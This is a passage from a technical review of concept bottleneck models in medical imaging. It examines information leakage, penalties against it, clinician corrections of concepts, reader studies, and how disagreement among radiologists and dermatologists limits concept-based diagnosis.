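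$$\underbrace{\log q(y \mid z)}_{\text{diagnosis}} \;+\; \beta \sum_j \underbrace{\log q(c_j \mid z_j)}_{\text{concept}} \;-\; \gamma \sum_j \underbrace{D_{KL}\big(p(z_j \mid x)\,\|\,q(z_j \mid c_j)\big)}_{\text{everything else}}.$$

The diagnosis term rewards a correct output, as in any network. The concept term rewards activations from which the annotator's label can be recovered, and $\beta$ plays the part of $\lambda$ in joint training. The last term compares two distributions of $z_j$: the one that the encoder produces from this particular image, and the one that somebody would predict from the label alone. For a yes-or-no concept, the predicted distribution is centred on 3 if the finding is present and on −3 if it is absent. With $t_j$ for that centre, the penalty is simply

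$$D_{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\hat c_j - t_j)^2.$$

In the mammogram example both women have the finding, so the penalty pulls both activations towards 3. If the encoder moves the cancers up to 5 and the scars down to 1, the label predictor can separate them well. This lowers the diagnosis loss by at most 0.69, but the penalty is 2 for each woman. With a gap of only 0.1, the penalty is 0.00125 each, but the noise hides most of the gap, and the diagnosis loss falls by at most 0.00125. When $\gamma$ is at least 1, no gap lowers the total loss. This is an advantage over a larger $\lambda$, which left room for a tiny gap because a steeper label predictor could always magnify it, whereas here a steeper predictor magnifies the noise as well. The fixed centres also determine what number to enter when a clinician corrects a finding.

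The penalty does not make an activation track the finding it is labelled with. On a film too blurred to show sclerosis, the value that minimises the expected penalty is still the best guess from the rest of the image, so the sclerosis activation would still rise when the joint space is narrowed.

The table gives the paper's results on two sets of images of simple objects and three sets of photographs. For each set, the researchers left some known factors out of the concept list. "Leaked" is the share of the uncertainty about those factors that the activations remove when the true concepts are known.

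| Images | Ordinary bottleneck: leaked / accuracy | Low $\gamma$: leaked / accuracy | High $\gamma$: leaked / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects) | 28.1% / 99.9% | 10.7% / 92.7% | 0.0% / 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (objects) | 18.1% / 100.0% | 2.5% / 100.0% | 0.0% / 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% / 73.8% | 18.0% / 72.4% | 17.6% / 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% / 77.6% | 3.4% / 78.3% | 2.4% / 73.5% |
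| Animals | 1.4% / 91.1% | 1.0% / 90.6% | 0.7% / 88.7% |

On the simple objects, a high $\gamma$ removed the leakage but also nearly all of the accuracy, because the listed concepts contain little information about an object's shape, which was the target. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* says that such a loss should not count against the method. That reasoning works for a benchmark, but a hospital would have no use for the model. The method did much less on photographs, which are closer to clinical images. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy by 3.3 points and removed hardly any of the leaked information.

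The middle column for Shapes3D also needs care. Measured leakage was only 2.5 per cent, yet the model was right every time, while two designs that pass yes-or-no values scored 29.7 per cent on the same task. The activations must have carried the shape itself, or something equivalent. The measure hardly registered this because it tested for the colours of the wall and the floor.

Choosing $\gamma$ is even harder in practice because nobody can measure leakage about unannotated factors. The paper suggests substitutes such as the Oracle Impurity Score. This score has known faults, but it ranked the paper's models in roughly the same order as ranking them by the amount of leaked information.

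### Penalising the leakage score itself

Moreau and colleagues take the concepts-task leakage score and turn it into a loss. The obstacle is that the usual estimates of mutual information give training no gradient, meaning no indication of which small change would lower the score. Their model, f-CBM, replaces each case with a small bell curve centred on its activation and adds the curves up, once for all cases and once for each class. If the curve for one class differs from the overall curve, the activation reveals something about the class. Because the curves are smooth, training can follow them downhill. For concept $i$, write $\Delta_i$ for the estimated information that the activation carries about the target, minus what the annotated concept carries. The loss is

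$$L_i = \frac{\Delta_i^2}{H(y)^2}.$$

Squaring penalises an activation that carries too little information about the target as well as one that carries too much. Training raises the weight of this loss gradually so that the encoder can learn the concepts first. In a model that sorts news articles, the activations for "athletic performance" at first differed visibly between articles about food, music and technology, although none of these topics has much to do with athletics. Later in training, the three distributions nearly merged.

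f-CBM's other change is to the label predictor, which learns a curve for each concept instead of a single weight and adds up the results. This helps when the relation between a graded finding and the diagnosis flattens out or bends. It does not help the chest X-ray model that has to recognise fluid on one side only. Each finding in that model is either absent or present, and a single weight already fits two values exactly, so the model instead needs a predictor that can combine findings.

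In a test on N24News, a collection of news articles with images, the leakage loss cut average concepts-task leakage (CTL) from 0.279 to 0.075 and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. The curves alone cut CTL from 0.208 to 0.145 and halved the concept error. The full results compare f-CBM with an ordinary network and with an independently trained bottleneck that passes continuous values.

| Task | Ordinary network: accuracy | Independent: accuracy / CTL | f-CBM: accuracy / CTL |
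|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 90.6% | 86.6% / 0.028 | 90.6% / 0.005 |
| N24News | 98.5% | 97.3% / 0.027 | 97.7% / 0.005 |
| 15 bird species, smaller encoder | 91.3% | 66.2% / 0.032 | 79.3% / 0.026 |
| 15 bird species, larger encoder | 95.8% | 72.3% / 0.025 | 85.3% / 0.045 |

f-CBM loses almost nothing on the news articles, but on the birds it loses 10 to 12 points compared with the ordinary network, about half of what independent training loses. With the larger encoder, the independent model predicts the bird concepts much better than f-CBM and also leaks less, contrary to Moreau and colleagues' claim that f-CBM has far less leakage than every competitor on every dataset.

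The low scores should be discounted somewhat because Moreau and colleagues judge f-CBM by the quantity they trained it to minimise. The loss is also computed for one concept at a time, so it could miss information in the difference between two activations, as with fur and tail, although interconcept leakage was low too. The concept values come from models that compare text and images, so a low score means only that the activation reveals no more than those automatic labels do. The experiments include no medical data.

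### Tying a concept to the image

Penalties on leakage can't correct an activation that responds to the wrong thing; that fix has to act on the encoder. Labelling the heart volumes in millilitres did this, and *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* does it for visible findings by showing the user what each activation responds to.

The model, GenCBM, first trains an image generator to produce realistic pictures from a list of numbers, and an encoder to find the numbers for a given picture. It then computes the concepts from those numbers. To examine "pleural effusion", GenCBM shifts the numbers in the direction that raises the effusion activation, generates a new picture and subtracts the original. It repeats this with larger and larger shifts, keeps the pixels that change most each time, and marks those that recur in at least five comparisons. Small shifts matter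 because a large one may also change features that tend to accompany the finding.

This has an advantage over a heatmap, which shows only the parts of the image that influenced the network. If the effusion activation depends on a drainage tube, a tube may appear in the altered picture. However, the user sees the generator's version of the patient's image. The pictures are only 256 pixels across, and the comparison cannot show a finding too small for the generator to reproduce.

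The researchers tested GenCBM on 3,611 skin-lesion photographs with seven concepts and on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays with 14 concepts. They measured concept prediction by F1, which is high only if a model detects most of the concepts that are present and raises few false alarms.

| Model | Skin lesions: average F1 | Chest X-rays: average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GenCBM | 63% | 39% |
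| Best competing model | 63% | 39% |

Grounding neither improved nor worsened concept prediction, and an F1 of 39 per cent is low. If misses and false alarms are equally common, 61 per cent of the findings the model reports are wrong, and outlining them precisely doesn't make them more useful.

The paper's main claim is that its outlines are more accurate than those of other models, but the evidence is a set of example images. The skin-lesion data include annotated locations, so the researchers could have measured how well the outlines overlap with them. They also do not report diagnostic accuracy, although they define a rule that classifies a lesion as melanoma if the model predicts at least two of the seven concepts. Because this rule only counts predicted concepts, it prevents the label predictor from exploiting information hidden in the decimals of the concept scores, an advantage the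 paper does not mention.

### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues against removing all leakage and defends what he calls *benign leakage*. When the concept list is incomplete, the image contains information about the diagnosis that none of the listed concepts can capture. A model without leakage must discard this information, and he argues that people will not use a model that is much less accurate than the alternative.

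The definition splits each concept's representation into $\bar C_i$, the part that an intervention changes, and $R_i$, the rest. With $R$ for all the remainders together, leakage is benign if two conditions hold:

$$I(Y;\,R \mid C) \approx I(Y;\,X \mid C), \qquad I(Y;\,\bar C_i \mid R_i,\,\hat C_{-i}) \approx I(Y;\,C_i \mid C_{-i}).$$

The left-hand condition, *sufficiency*, requires the remainders to hold everything the image shows about the diagnosis beyond the named concepts. The right-hand condition, *localisation*, requires the named part to contribute as much as the true finding would. Localisation would fail if the remainder already contained a copy of the finding, because the named part would then add nothing.

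Espinosa Zarlenga trains such a model with an added loss, $L_{int}$, which is the error in the diagnosis after the annotators' values have replaced all the named activations and the unnamed ones are left unchanged. Adding this loss lengthened training by about 10 per cent for concept embedding models. He tested it on the bird task with 22 concepts, using a model with 500 additional unnamed activations.

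| | Independent bottleneck | Unnamed channel with $L_{int}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Concept AUC | 93.9% | 93.7% |
| Shared with an independent model's five largest weights | 4.45 of 5 | 4.31 of 5 |

The last row compares which activations have the largest weights for each species. Without $L_{int}$, the overlap was only 2.01. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the model with the channel uses concepts much as an independent model does, and asks why anyone should call it less interpretable.

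The weights alone do not show how much the unnamed activations contribute to the model's predictions. Named activations lie between 0 and 1, while unnamed ones are unbounded, so a small weight on an unnamed activation can contribute more than a large weight on a named one. There are also 500 unnamed activations, and their many small contributions can add up to more than five large ones. The accuracy figures suggest that the unnamed activations matter a good deal, since the model is nearly 26 points more accurate than the independent model with almost the same concept AUC.

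$L_{int}$ also does not guarantee localisation. If the unnamed channel held the diagnosis, the loss would be zero whatever the concepts were. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that optimising localisation directly is probably intractable and relies on neural networks tending to learn simple solutions. His experiments partly support this, because correcting the concepts improved the models trained with $L_{int}$.

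A faithful model with too few concepts explains the disease badly, but it explains its own output completely. A reviewer who has to establish why it called a lesion malignant knows that the same findings always give the same answer, and can see when the findings are too few. With 500 unnamed activations, two lesions with identical findings can get opposite diagnoses, and the reviewer cannot find out why. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with an incomplete list of concepts can fully explain its predictions, whether it leaks or not, but this confuses explaining the disease with explaining the model's output.

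The sufficiency condition makes the problem worse in clinical use because it requires the channel to keep everything in the image that predicts the diagnosis. That includes clusters of calcium specks, but also a marker that one hospital prints on its films. Espinosa Zarlenga considers such shortcuts a legitimate concern but a general problem of neural networks, and he does not try to address them, though they may be a clinical reviewer's main concern.

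His figures probably also overstate how much accuracy medical models would lose by being faithful, because he dropped bird concepts at random, while clinicians would normally list the most important findings first. The loss can still be large, as it is on Knee-xRAI's audit path, and a reviewer could reasonably accept some unexplained accuracy if the alternative were many more missed cancers.

His results do not support leakage within a labelled concept's activation. In an ordinary bottleneck, correcting a concept overwrites its activation, along with any extra information it carried. On a task that used nine of 85 animal concepts, ordinary bottlenecks became more accurate with $L_{int}$ but lost accuracy as he corrected their concepts. The designs that kept their accuracy stored the extra information where corrections could not overwrite it.

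### More named concepts, or a declared channel

If the listed findings don't provide enough information, a developer can add findings to the list or add an unnamed channel and disclose it. Parisini and colleagues recommend first checking whether the list is the problem by training several predictors, from a simple linear one to more flexible ones, on the annotators' own values. If a more flexible predictor does well where the linear one fails, the linear one was too simple. If none does well, the list is incomplete.

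Adding the missing findings is the better repair when clinicians can name them. For the skin lesions, adding the eight missing features would bring the attainable accuracy back to almost 100 per cent, and a dermatologist could check each one. To look for candidates, Mahinpei and colleagues suggest checking whether soft values predict the diagnosis much better than yes-or-no values. If they do, an expert may be able to split a concept into more useful parts. However, somebody has to annotate every training image again for each new finding, and rare findings may have too few examples to learn from. When no further concepts are available, Parisini and colleagues conclude that the task does not suit a concept-based model with the data at hand.

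A declared channel needs no annotation, but it doesn't by itself prevent leakage into the named activations. Moreau and colleagues tested CT-CBM, which uses a side channel during training to capture what the concepts miss, then removes it. On N24News its average CTL was still 0.377, compared with 0.027 for the independent model. It is safer to train the concept encoder without the diagnosis, freeze it, and only then fit the channel. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* proposes a related design for future work, in which one extra activation holds the unlisted information while the penalty limits each named activation to its own concept.

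The channel's share of each decision should also be visible. With a linear label predictor this is easy, because the score is a sum:

$$\text{score} = \underbrace{\sum_j w_j\,\hat c_j}_{\text{named findings}} + \underbrace{v^{\top}\psi(x)}_{\text{unnamed channel}}.$$

Suppose that a lesion counts as malignant above a score of 1 and that an average lesion scores 0. If the named findings on the screen add 0.4 to a lesion's score and the channel adds 2.1, the dermatologist knows that the findings alone would not have led to this diagnosis. Knee-xRAI could offer a similar comparison without new training, since it already computes one grade from its measurements and another from the measurements and the image together. When the two grades agree, the radiologist can justify the grade by the measurements. Otherwise, the direct encoding of the image has changed the answer.

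## Does correcting a concept help the clinician correct the decision?

A radiologist who disagrees with a named finding can overwrite it, and the model then recomputes its diagnosis. Many experiments instead use *simulated corrections*, in which a program replaces the model's concept value with the one stored in the dataset and checks whether the diagnosis improves. In practice, a clinician has to notice the mistake first, and the value she enters may also be wrong.

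Simulation leaves out the clinician's errors because it treats the stored values as correct. Suppose an encoder classifies the margin of a breast mass correctly in 92 per cent of cases and a clinician does so in 88 per cent. Simulated corrections raise accuracy on the margin to 100 per cent. If the clinician overwrites the encoder whenever she disagrees with it, the model uses her reading in every case, and accuracy falls to 88 per cent.

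### Knee X-rays and the readers' stored values

Koh and colleagues ran the experiment that later work builds on, using their knee X-ray model. Before any correction, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. On 11,320 test observations, the error in the predicted grade was between 0.418 and 0.435, depending on the training procedure, compared with 0.441 for the same network trained without concepts. The sequential model matched that network with about a quarter of the training data.

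They then ranked the ten concepts by how much correcting each one alone improved the predicted grade on a separate set of films, and replaced concepts on the test films in that order. Replacing the first two cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, which nearly halves the squared error. With all ten replaced, the independent model did best, as expected, because its label predictor had learned from the readers' values.

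The corrections came from the radiologists who read the films for the Osteoarthritis Initiative. Two of them scored joint space narrowing on each film, and one scored the other findings. Koh and colleagues therefore suggest that a single radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but they say careful studies with people are needed to show this.

The stored values probably make the corrections look more effective than they are. Unscored osteophytes and sclerosis are recorded as zeros because the participant's grades were low, so inserting those zeros gives the model part of the answer. A radiologist looking at the same knee might enter a small bone spur instead of a zero. The narrowing scores do not have this problem.

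It is also unclear how much a radiologist would gain from correcting concepts. The Kellgren–Lawrence grade is based on the named findings, so someone who has checked all ten can usually grade the knee without the model. Corrections make more sense where people can judge the concepts more easily than the target. Koh and colleagues give the example of bird identification, where someone can see a bird's wing colour without knowing its species.

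Some versions of the knee model gained less from corrections, or got worse. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the activations matched the named findings less well, and replacing them with the readers' values slightly increased the error. A linear label predictor also gained less than the small network, although the two were about equally accurate before correction. Koh and colleagues could not explain this. Perhaps the grade is not a weighted sum of the findings, and the encoder's errors hide the linear predictor's poor fit until someone enters the correct values.

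### Breast masses and suspected appendicitis

In the knee data, radiologists supplied both the findings and the grade. Bunnell, Glaser and colleagues (2024), in *Learning a Clinically-Relevant Concept Bottleneck for Lesion Detection in Breast Ultrasound*, simulated corrections using cancer status from a tumour registry, which does not depend on anyone's reading of the images. They used 8,854 ultrasound images of 994 women. A radiologist with eight years of experience, who did not know which women had cancer, recorded the shape, orientation, margin and echo pattern of each mass, and how the tissue behind it looked. The model reduces each property to "suggests cancer" or "suggests a benign mass".

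The researchers corrected only the concepts that the model had got wrong, in two ways. A minimal correction moves the activation just past the midpoint, giving the right answer a probability of 0.51, while a maximal correction gives it a probability of 0.99. The table gives the AUC for cancer, counting a mass as found if the model's outline overlaps the radiologist's by at least half.

| Label predictor | No correction | Minimal (0.51) | Maximal (0.99) |
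|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.863 | 0.885 | 0.839 |
| Non-linear | 0.865 | 0.875 | 0.823 |
| Non-linear with a side channel | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.851 |

Entering the radiologist's finding with near certainty made all three models perform worse than leaving the mistakes in place. Bunnell and colleagues think this is likely because the label predictor was trained on the encoder's graded outputs, so such extreme values fall outside its training data.

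Correcting only the wrong concepts may add to the damage. Suppose two masses both have an irregular margin, and the encoder gives this concept a probability of 0.7 for the first mass and 0.3 for the second. The first value is already above 0.5, so the radiologist leaves it unchanged, but correcting the second raises it to 0.99. If the bottleneck passes logits, the two values are 0.85 and 4.6, so the margin contributes more than five times as much to a linear predictor's output for the second mass, although the radiologist saw an irregular margin in both.

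The minimal correction improved the results, but it represents a finding as barely more likely than not, and a radiologist who marks a margin as irregular means something stronger. Much of the improvement may come from removing a confident mistake, and little from the finding itself.

The improvement is also small. For the linear model, the 95 per cent confidence intervals run from 0.833 to 0.892 without correction and from 0.857 to 0.912 with it. The paper's abstract reports an improvement from 0.876 to 0.885, but none of the bottleneck models scored 0.876. Only the comparison network without concepts did, when the outlines had to overlap by three quarters. At that threshold, it scores higher than all three uncorrected bottlenecks, which score between 0.861 and 0.871. At the looser threshold, it scores 0.850, which is lower than all three.

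Minimal corrections did not improve the model with a side channel, and maximal corrections lowered its AUC from 0.875 to 0.851. The drop means that the model must use the named findings at least partly, although Bunnell and colleagues take the result for minimal corrections as a sign that it does not use them.

Marcinkevičs, Reis Wolfertstetter and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and intervenable ultrasonography-based machine learning models for pediatric appendicitis*, built a concept bottleneck from the records of 579 children and adolescents admitted to a German hospital with suspected appendicitis. The concepts are findings that experts recorded from the ultrasound examinations. Marcinkevičs and colleagues report an AUC of 0.80 for diagnosis, similar to that of ordinary networks trained on the same images. Because the data are retrospective, researchers can use the stored findings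 to simulate corrections, but the data don't include any clinician's response to the model.

In this work, each patient has between 1 and 15 images, and some findings are visible in only some of them. The model therefore combines the images before it predicts a finding, and a clinician who wants to check whether that finding needs correcting has to search the set for the image that shows it.

The other feature, present in one version of the model, is an unnamed channel for information that the listed findings miss. Koh and colleagues had warned that such a channel may carry its own version of a finding, in which case a clinician's correction to the named finding only partly changes the model's answer. A training penalty is meant to prevent this duplication by pushing the channel towards statistical independence from the predicted findings.

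The diagnosis depends more on the images than it did in the breast study. Surgeons operated on 234 of the patients, and tissue examination determined the diagnosis for those whose appendix was removed. The other 345 counted as having appendicitis if the appendix was at least 6 mm wide and a clinical score was at least 4. Marcinkevičs and colleagues call this rule a proxy for the true disease status. Because the rule includes an ultrasound measurement, correcting an ultrasound finding could bring the model's output closer to the recorded diagnosis but not to the true one.

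### Corrections from people who are unsure

A clinician may doubt a finding without being ready to reverse it. Simulations that use stored labels rarely account for this doubt, and Bunnell and colleagues excluded 172 images because the radiologist was unsure where the lesion was or how to describe it.

Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, let people correct a concept by giving a probability. They recruited 89 crowdworkers, who were not chosen for medical knowledge, to describe two bird photographs each. For each of 28 properties, such as wing colour, participants picked the options they thought plausible and dragged bars to show how likely each one was. This produced 4,984 answers with likelihood ratings.

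The participants set small probabilities too low and large ones too high. Most were right roughly as often as their stated probabilities implied, but a few were far off. Many answers were exactly 50, which was the interface's default.

These answers were difficult for concept embedding models to use. Corrections sometimes fixed a wrong species prediction and sometimes made a correct one wrong. Training on uncertain labels reduced this harm but did not eliminate it, and in an experiment with handwritten digits, too much uncertainty in the training labels was also harmful.

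The original bird dataset records whether each annotator was "guessing", "probably" right or "definitely" right, and a developer has to turn "probably" into a number. Collins and colleagues tried several numbers and found that the choice sometimes greatly changed the accuracy after correction. The breast ultrasound results later showed a similar sensitivity on clinical images, where the same finding helped when entered as 0.51 and did harm when entered as 0.99.

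CheXpert is the only medical dataset in the study of human uncertainty, and its uncertainty is mostly simulated. The model predicts "No Finding" on a chest X-ray from 13 other labels. To simulate uncertain corrections, the researchers drew each value at random, from 0 to $\delta$ if the finding was absent and from $1-\delta$ to 1 if it was present. Corrections became markedly less useful even at low $\delta$.

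This procedure only roughly imitates a radiologist's uncertainty. At $\delta = 0.6$, a present finding can get 0.45 and an absent one 0.55, so the procedure introduces mistakes as well as uncertainty. It also spreads the uncertainty evenly, whereas a radiologist's would concentrate on films that are hard to read.

CheXpert also has its own "uncertain" labels, which make up about 5 per cent of the annotations. Entering zero for these made corrections less useful than entering a higher value, because the model then received the same value for "uncertain" and "absent". However, Collins and colleagues point out that the label may reflect a doctor's doubt or a problem in extracting the annotation. No radiologist entered a probability in any of their experiments.

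### What reader studies measure

Studies that show explanations to clinicians come closer to clinical use, but they measure different things. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025), in *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*, measured how relevant explanations look. Their model, XpertXAI, learned from phrases in radiology reports to predict 17 concepts that a radiologist helped choose, such as "mass" and "enlarged heart". A decision tree then uses these concepts to assign one of six chest X-ray labels.

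One radiologist with more than ten years of experience rated the explanations for 60 X-rays, 40 with lung cancer and 20 healthy, from 0 (fully irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant). XpertXAI's explanations scored 3 on all the healthy X-rays and most of the cancer X-rays, while heatmaps from other methods mostly scored 0. The only complaint about XpertXAI was that it sometimes confused masses with nodules.

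These scores are weak evidence of what drives the diagnosis. XpertXAI's explanation consists of the two concepts with the highest scores, whether or not the decision tree relied on them for that film. The only concept for a healthy film is "unremarkable", so the explanation almost repeats the diagnosis. The radiologist also seems to have grouped the report phrases into concepts, and would naturally find those concepts relevant. Rafferty and colleagues did not test whether the explanations changed anyone's diagnosis.

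XpertXAI reportedly classifies films better than an ordinary network, with an F1 of 0.866 against 0.740. The comparison is hard to interpret because the ordinary network's reported precision is 0.555 and its recall is 0.731, and F1 cannot be higher than both if all three figures use the same averaging.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that explains the basis of its melanoma predictions. According to a review, *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* (2024), the explanations made clinicians more confident in their diagnoses and more trusting of the system's help. Neither result shows that the diagnoses improved, since a clinician can become more confident in a wrong answer.

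A later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), did measure accuracy. 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 magnified images of melanomas and moles using a system that gave detailed explanations in dermatological terms. Balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles) was 2.8 percentage points higher than with a system that gave no explanations. If half the images were melanomas, that is about one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists.

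This is better evidence that explanations can help clinicians than any simulated correction, because the result includes the dermatologists' own mistakes. But it only shows how an explanation affects the reader, not what happens when the reader changes a concept and the model recalculates. Research on such explanations is also fairly sparse. A systematic review, *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, found 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer, and only eight used written explanations based on concepts familiar to dermatologists.

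Readers' accuracy can rise even when they catch fewer of the model's errors. Suppose a model is right about 90 of 100 lesions. Without explanations, a dermatologist overrules 8 of its correct answers and 6 of its 10 errors, so she gets 88 lesions right. Explanations make her trust the model more, and she now overrules only 3 of its correct answers and 3 of its errors. She gets 90 right, but she catches half as many of the model's errors.

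To detect this, a study has to report results separately for the cases where the model is wrong. In the eye-tracking study, dermatologists fixed their eyes on the images more often when they disagreed with a system, which the researchers interpret as a higher mental load. The dermatologists may have been checking the system's answer more carefully, or the disagreement may have confused them.

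## What does disagreement among clinicians do to the model?

A concept activation can track a finding only if people agree on when the finding is present, and clinicians often don't. Suppose 100 radiologists look at the same hazy patch on a chest X-ray and 60 of them call it a lung opacity. An encoder trained on their labels does best by returning 0.6, which a clinician would read as a 60 per cent chance of an opacity. But the 0.6 may instead reflect disagreement about the term, because the other 40 radiologists may have seen the same haze but reserve "lung opacity" for something denser.

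### How much readers agree

The share of images on which two readers agree makes rare findings look reliable. Two people who each report a finding on a random 5 per cent of X-rays, without looking at them, agree on more than 90 per cent. *Fleiss' kappa* corrects for this. Suppose that $n$ readers assess each of $N$ images, that $n_{ij}$ of them put image $i$ in category $j$ (such as "present" or "absent"), and that $p_j$ is the share of all readings in category $j$. Then

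$$P_i = \frac{\sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1)}{n(n-1)}, \qquad \bar P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i P_i, \qquad P_e = \sum_j p_j^2, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\bar P - P_e}{1-P_e}.$$

$P_i$ is the share of pairs of readers who agree about image $i$, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if readers assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

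For example, two readers assess 100 X-rays. Both report a finding on 8 of them, neither reports it on 88, and only one reports it on the remaining 4. They agree on 96 per cent. One reading in ten is positive, so the agreement expected by chance is $P_e = 0.1^2 + 0.9^2 = 0.82$ and kappa is $0.14/0.18 \approx 0.78$. If half the readings were positive and they still disagreed on 4 X-rays, kappa would be 0.92.

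For *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) asked 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries to talk through chest X-rays aloud, then extracted the findings from the transcripts and sorted them under 14 headings. They measured agreement on 22,712 X-rays with at least two readings each. These had 47,297 readings in all, so most had only two. The last column of the table converts kappa into the chance that a second reader confirms a finding the first has reported, assuming that readers report the finding in one reading out of ten.

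| Finding | Fleiss' kappa | Chance of confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 0.92 | 93% |
| Pleural effusion | 0.90 | 91% |
| Fracture | 0.70 | 73% |
| Consolidation | 0.61 | 65% |
| Lung lesion | 0.60 | 64% |
| Lung opacity | 0.44 | 50% |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 0.36 | 42% |
| Pneumonia | 0.30 | 37% |
| "Pleural other" | 0.23 | 31% |

A model with "pleural effusion" and "lung opacity" among its concepts would display both the same way, although radiologists agree much more on one than the other.

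Radiologists also agreed less on opacity than on most other findings in Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026), *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*. Three of 17 specialist chest radiologists checked each of 1,000 X-rays. Kappa was 0.48 for airspace opacity and between 0.74 and 0.81 for most other findings. These values somewhat overstate agreement between readers, because Wei and colleagues compared each reader with a majority vote that included that reader. When three readers split two to one, only one of the three pairs agrees, but two of the three readers match the majority. The readers also all started from the same list of findings, which a language model had suggested.

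The evidence for dermoscopy (magnified photography of the skin) is less direct. Nápoles, Grau and Salgueiro (2026), in *Concept Inconsistency in Dermoscopic Concept Bottleneck Models*, point to two known sources of disagreement. Regular and irregular globules lie on a continuum, and the blue-whitish veil of a melanoma resembles the blue-grey speckling of a regressing mole. They trained 19 image networks to predict seven dermoscopic criteria, and the best matched the annotators' values only about 70 per cent of the time. They attribute this to noisy annotations, but a dataset of about a thousand images may be too small for the networks to learn the criteria well.

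### Four reasons to disagree

Readers can disagree because one of them makes a mistake, the image is ambiguous, they define the finding differently, or they differ in skill. Collecting more labels helps much more with some of these causes than with others.

*Slips* are errors that a reader would correct on a second look, such as clicking the wrong box. Having more readers label each image solves this problem. If each reader slips independently on 10 per cent of images, the majority vote of three readers is wrong on 2.8 per cent and that of five readers on 0.9 per cent.

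*Ambiguous images* do not contain enough information to show whether a finding is present. Additional labels help by showing how ambiguous an image is, but only a better image or another test can settle the question. In CheXthought, readers used phrases such as "cannot exclude" in 84 per cent of their readings of poor-quality X-rays, compared with 44 per cent for good ones.

Clinicians who see the same thing in an image can still disagree about its label because they use *different definitions* of the concept. Collecting more labels shows how many clinicians use each definition, but the majority label then depends on who took part. Writing down one definition before anyone labels the images fixes this.

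*Differences in skill* can make a majority vote less accurate than a single reader. If three readers each independently recognise a subtle fracture 40 per cent of the time, the majority recognises it only 35 per cent of the time. More labels help only if they come from better readers, or if an independent test such as a CT scan shows which readers to trust.

Sharma and colleagues conclude from the pattern of kappas that unclear definitions are the main source of disagreement in their data. Fractures and "pleural other" are both rare, but readers agree well on fractures and poorly on "pleural other", a heading that covers thickening, plaques, calcification and scarring. The comparison shows that rarity alone doesn't explain the disagreement, but it doesn't rule out ambiguous images, since scarring may be harder to see than a broken rib. The extraction may also have contributed. If it had filed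 every mention of plaques or thickening under "pleural other", two readers who chose different words would still have counted as agreeing.

Other figures from the same study give the conclusion some support. Readers hedged in only 50 per cent of the readings that mentioned an enlarged cardiomediastinum, close to the 48 per cent for pneumothorax. Yet their kappa for enlarged cardiomediastinum was 0.36. Confident readers who contradict each other probably have different thresholds for "enlarged". But hedging is a crude guide, because readers hedged in 74 per cent of the readings that mentioned pleural effusion, on which they agreed very well. A direct test would be to give the same readers a written definition and measure kappa again.

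Clinicians can also agree with each other and be wrong. Kappa rose from 0.68 among second-year trainees to 0.79 among staff radiologists, yet the staff radiologists' findings matched the original hospital reports least often (61 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for fellows). Each report came from a single radiologist, so the match rate cannot establish whether the staff were right, and neither can their high kappa.

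### Identical findings, different diagnoses

If two lesions have the same recorded findings but different diagnoses, a label predictor that receives only those findings must get one of them wrong. Nápoles and colleagues counted such conflicts using rough set theory, a branch of mathematics about which cases a given set of descriptions can distinguish. They studied Derm7pt, the skin-lesion dataset used in some of the intervention tests above. Each of its 1,011 images has one recorded value for each of seven criteria, such as streaks, pigment network and blue-whitish veil.

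A lesion's *concept profile* is the full set of values recorded for it. Derm7pt contains 305 different profiles, and 50 of them (16.4 per cent) include both melanomas and other lesions. For these 50, a label predictor can do no better than give every lesion the more common diagnosis in its profile.

| Recorded findings | Melanoma | Other | Most that one answer can get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular streaks, irregular dots and globules, blue-whitish veil | 2 | 2 | 2 of 4 |
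| Diffuse irregular pigmentation, white areas of regression | 1 | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| All 50 profiles in conflict | 136 | 170 | 226 of 306 |
| The other 255 profiles | 116 | 589 | 705 of 705 |
| Whole dataset | 252 | 759 | 931 of 1,011 |

The ceiling on accuracy is therefore

$$\frac{705 + 226}{1{,}011} = 92.1\%.$$

Calling every lesion benign would already give 75.1 per cent accuracy, so the conflicts remove about a third of the possible improvement. They also affect the most important cases, since 54 per cent of the melanomas share a profile with at least one benign lesion.

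Nápoles and colleagues state that no hard bottleneck can exceed this ceiling of 92.1 per cent on the full dataset, and that any concept bottleneck model that does must be using leaked information. But their proof assumes that the label predictor receives the *annotators'* values, while in a working model it receives the encoder's predictions. The encoder can give different predictions for two lesions with the same annotations, and if those differences correlate with the diagnosis, a hard model can exceed the ceiling. That could be leakage, but the encoder could also have read a criterion correctly where the annotator got it wrong.

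The ceiling is probably lower than 92.1 per cent for new patients. The 1,011 images are spread over 305 profiles, so many profiles contain only a few lesions, and a profile with a single lesion cannot be in conflict. A larger collection would put more lesions in each profile and reveal conflicts that do not appear in this one.

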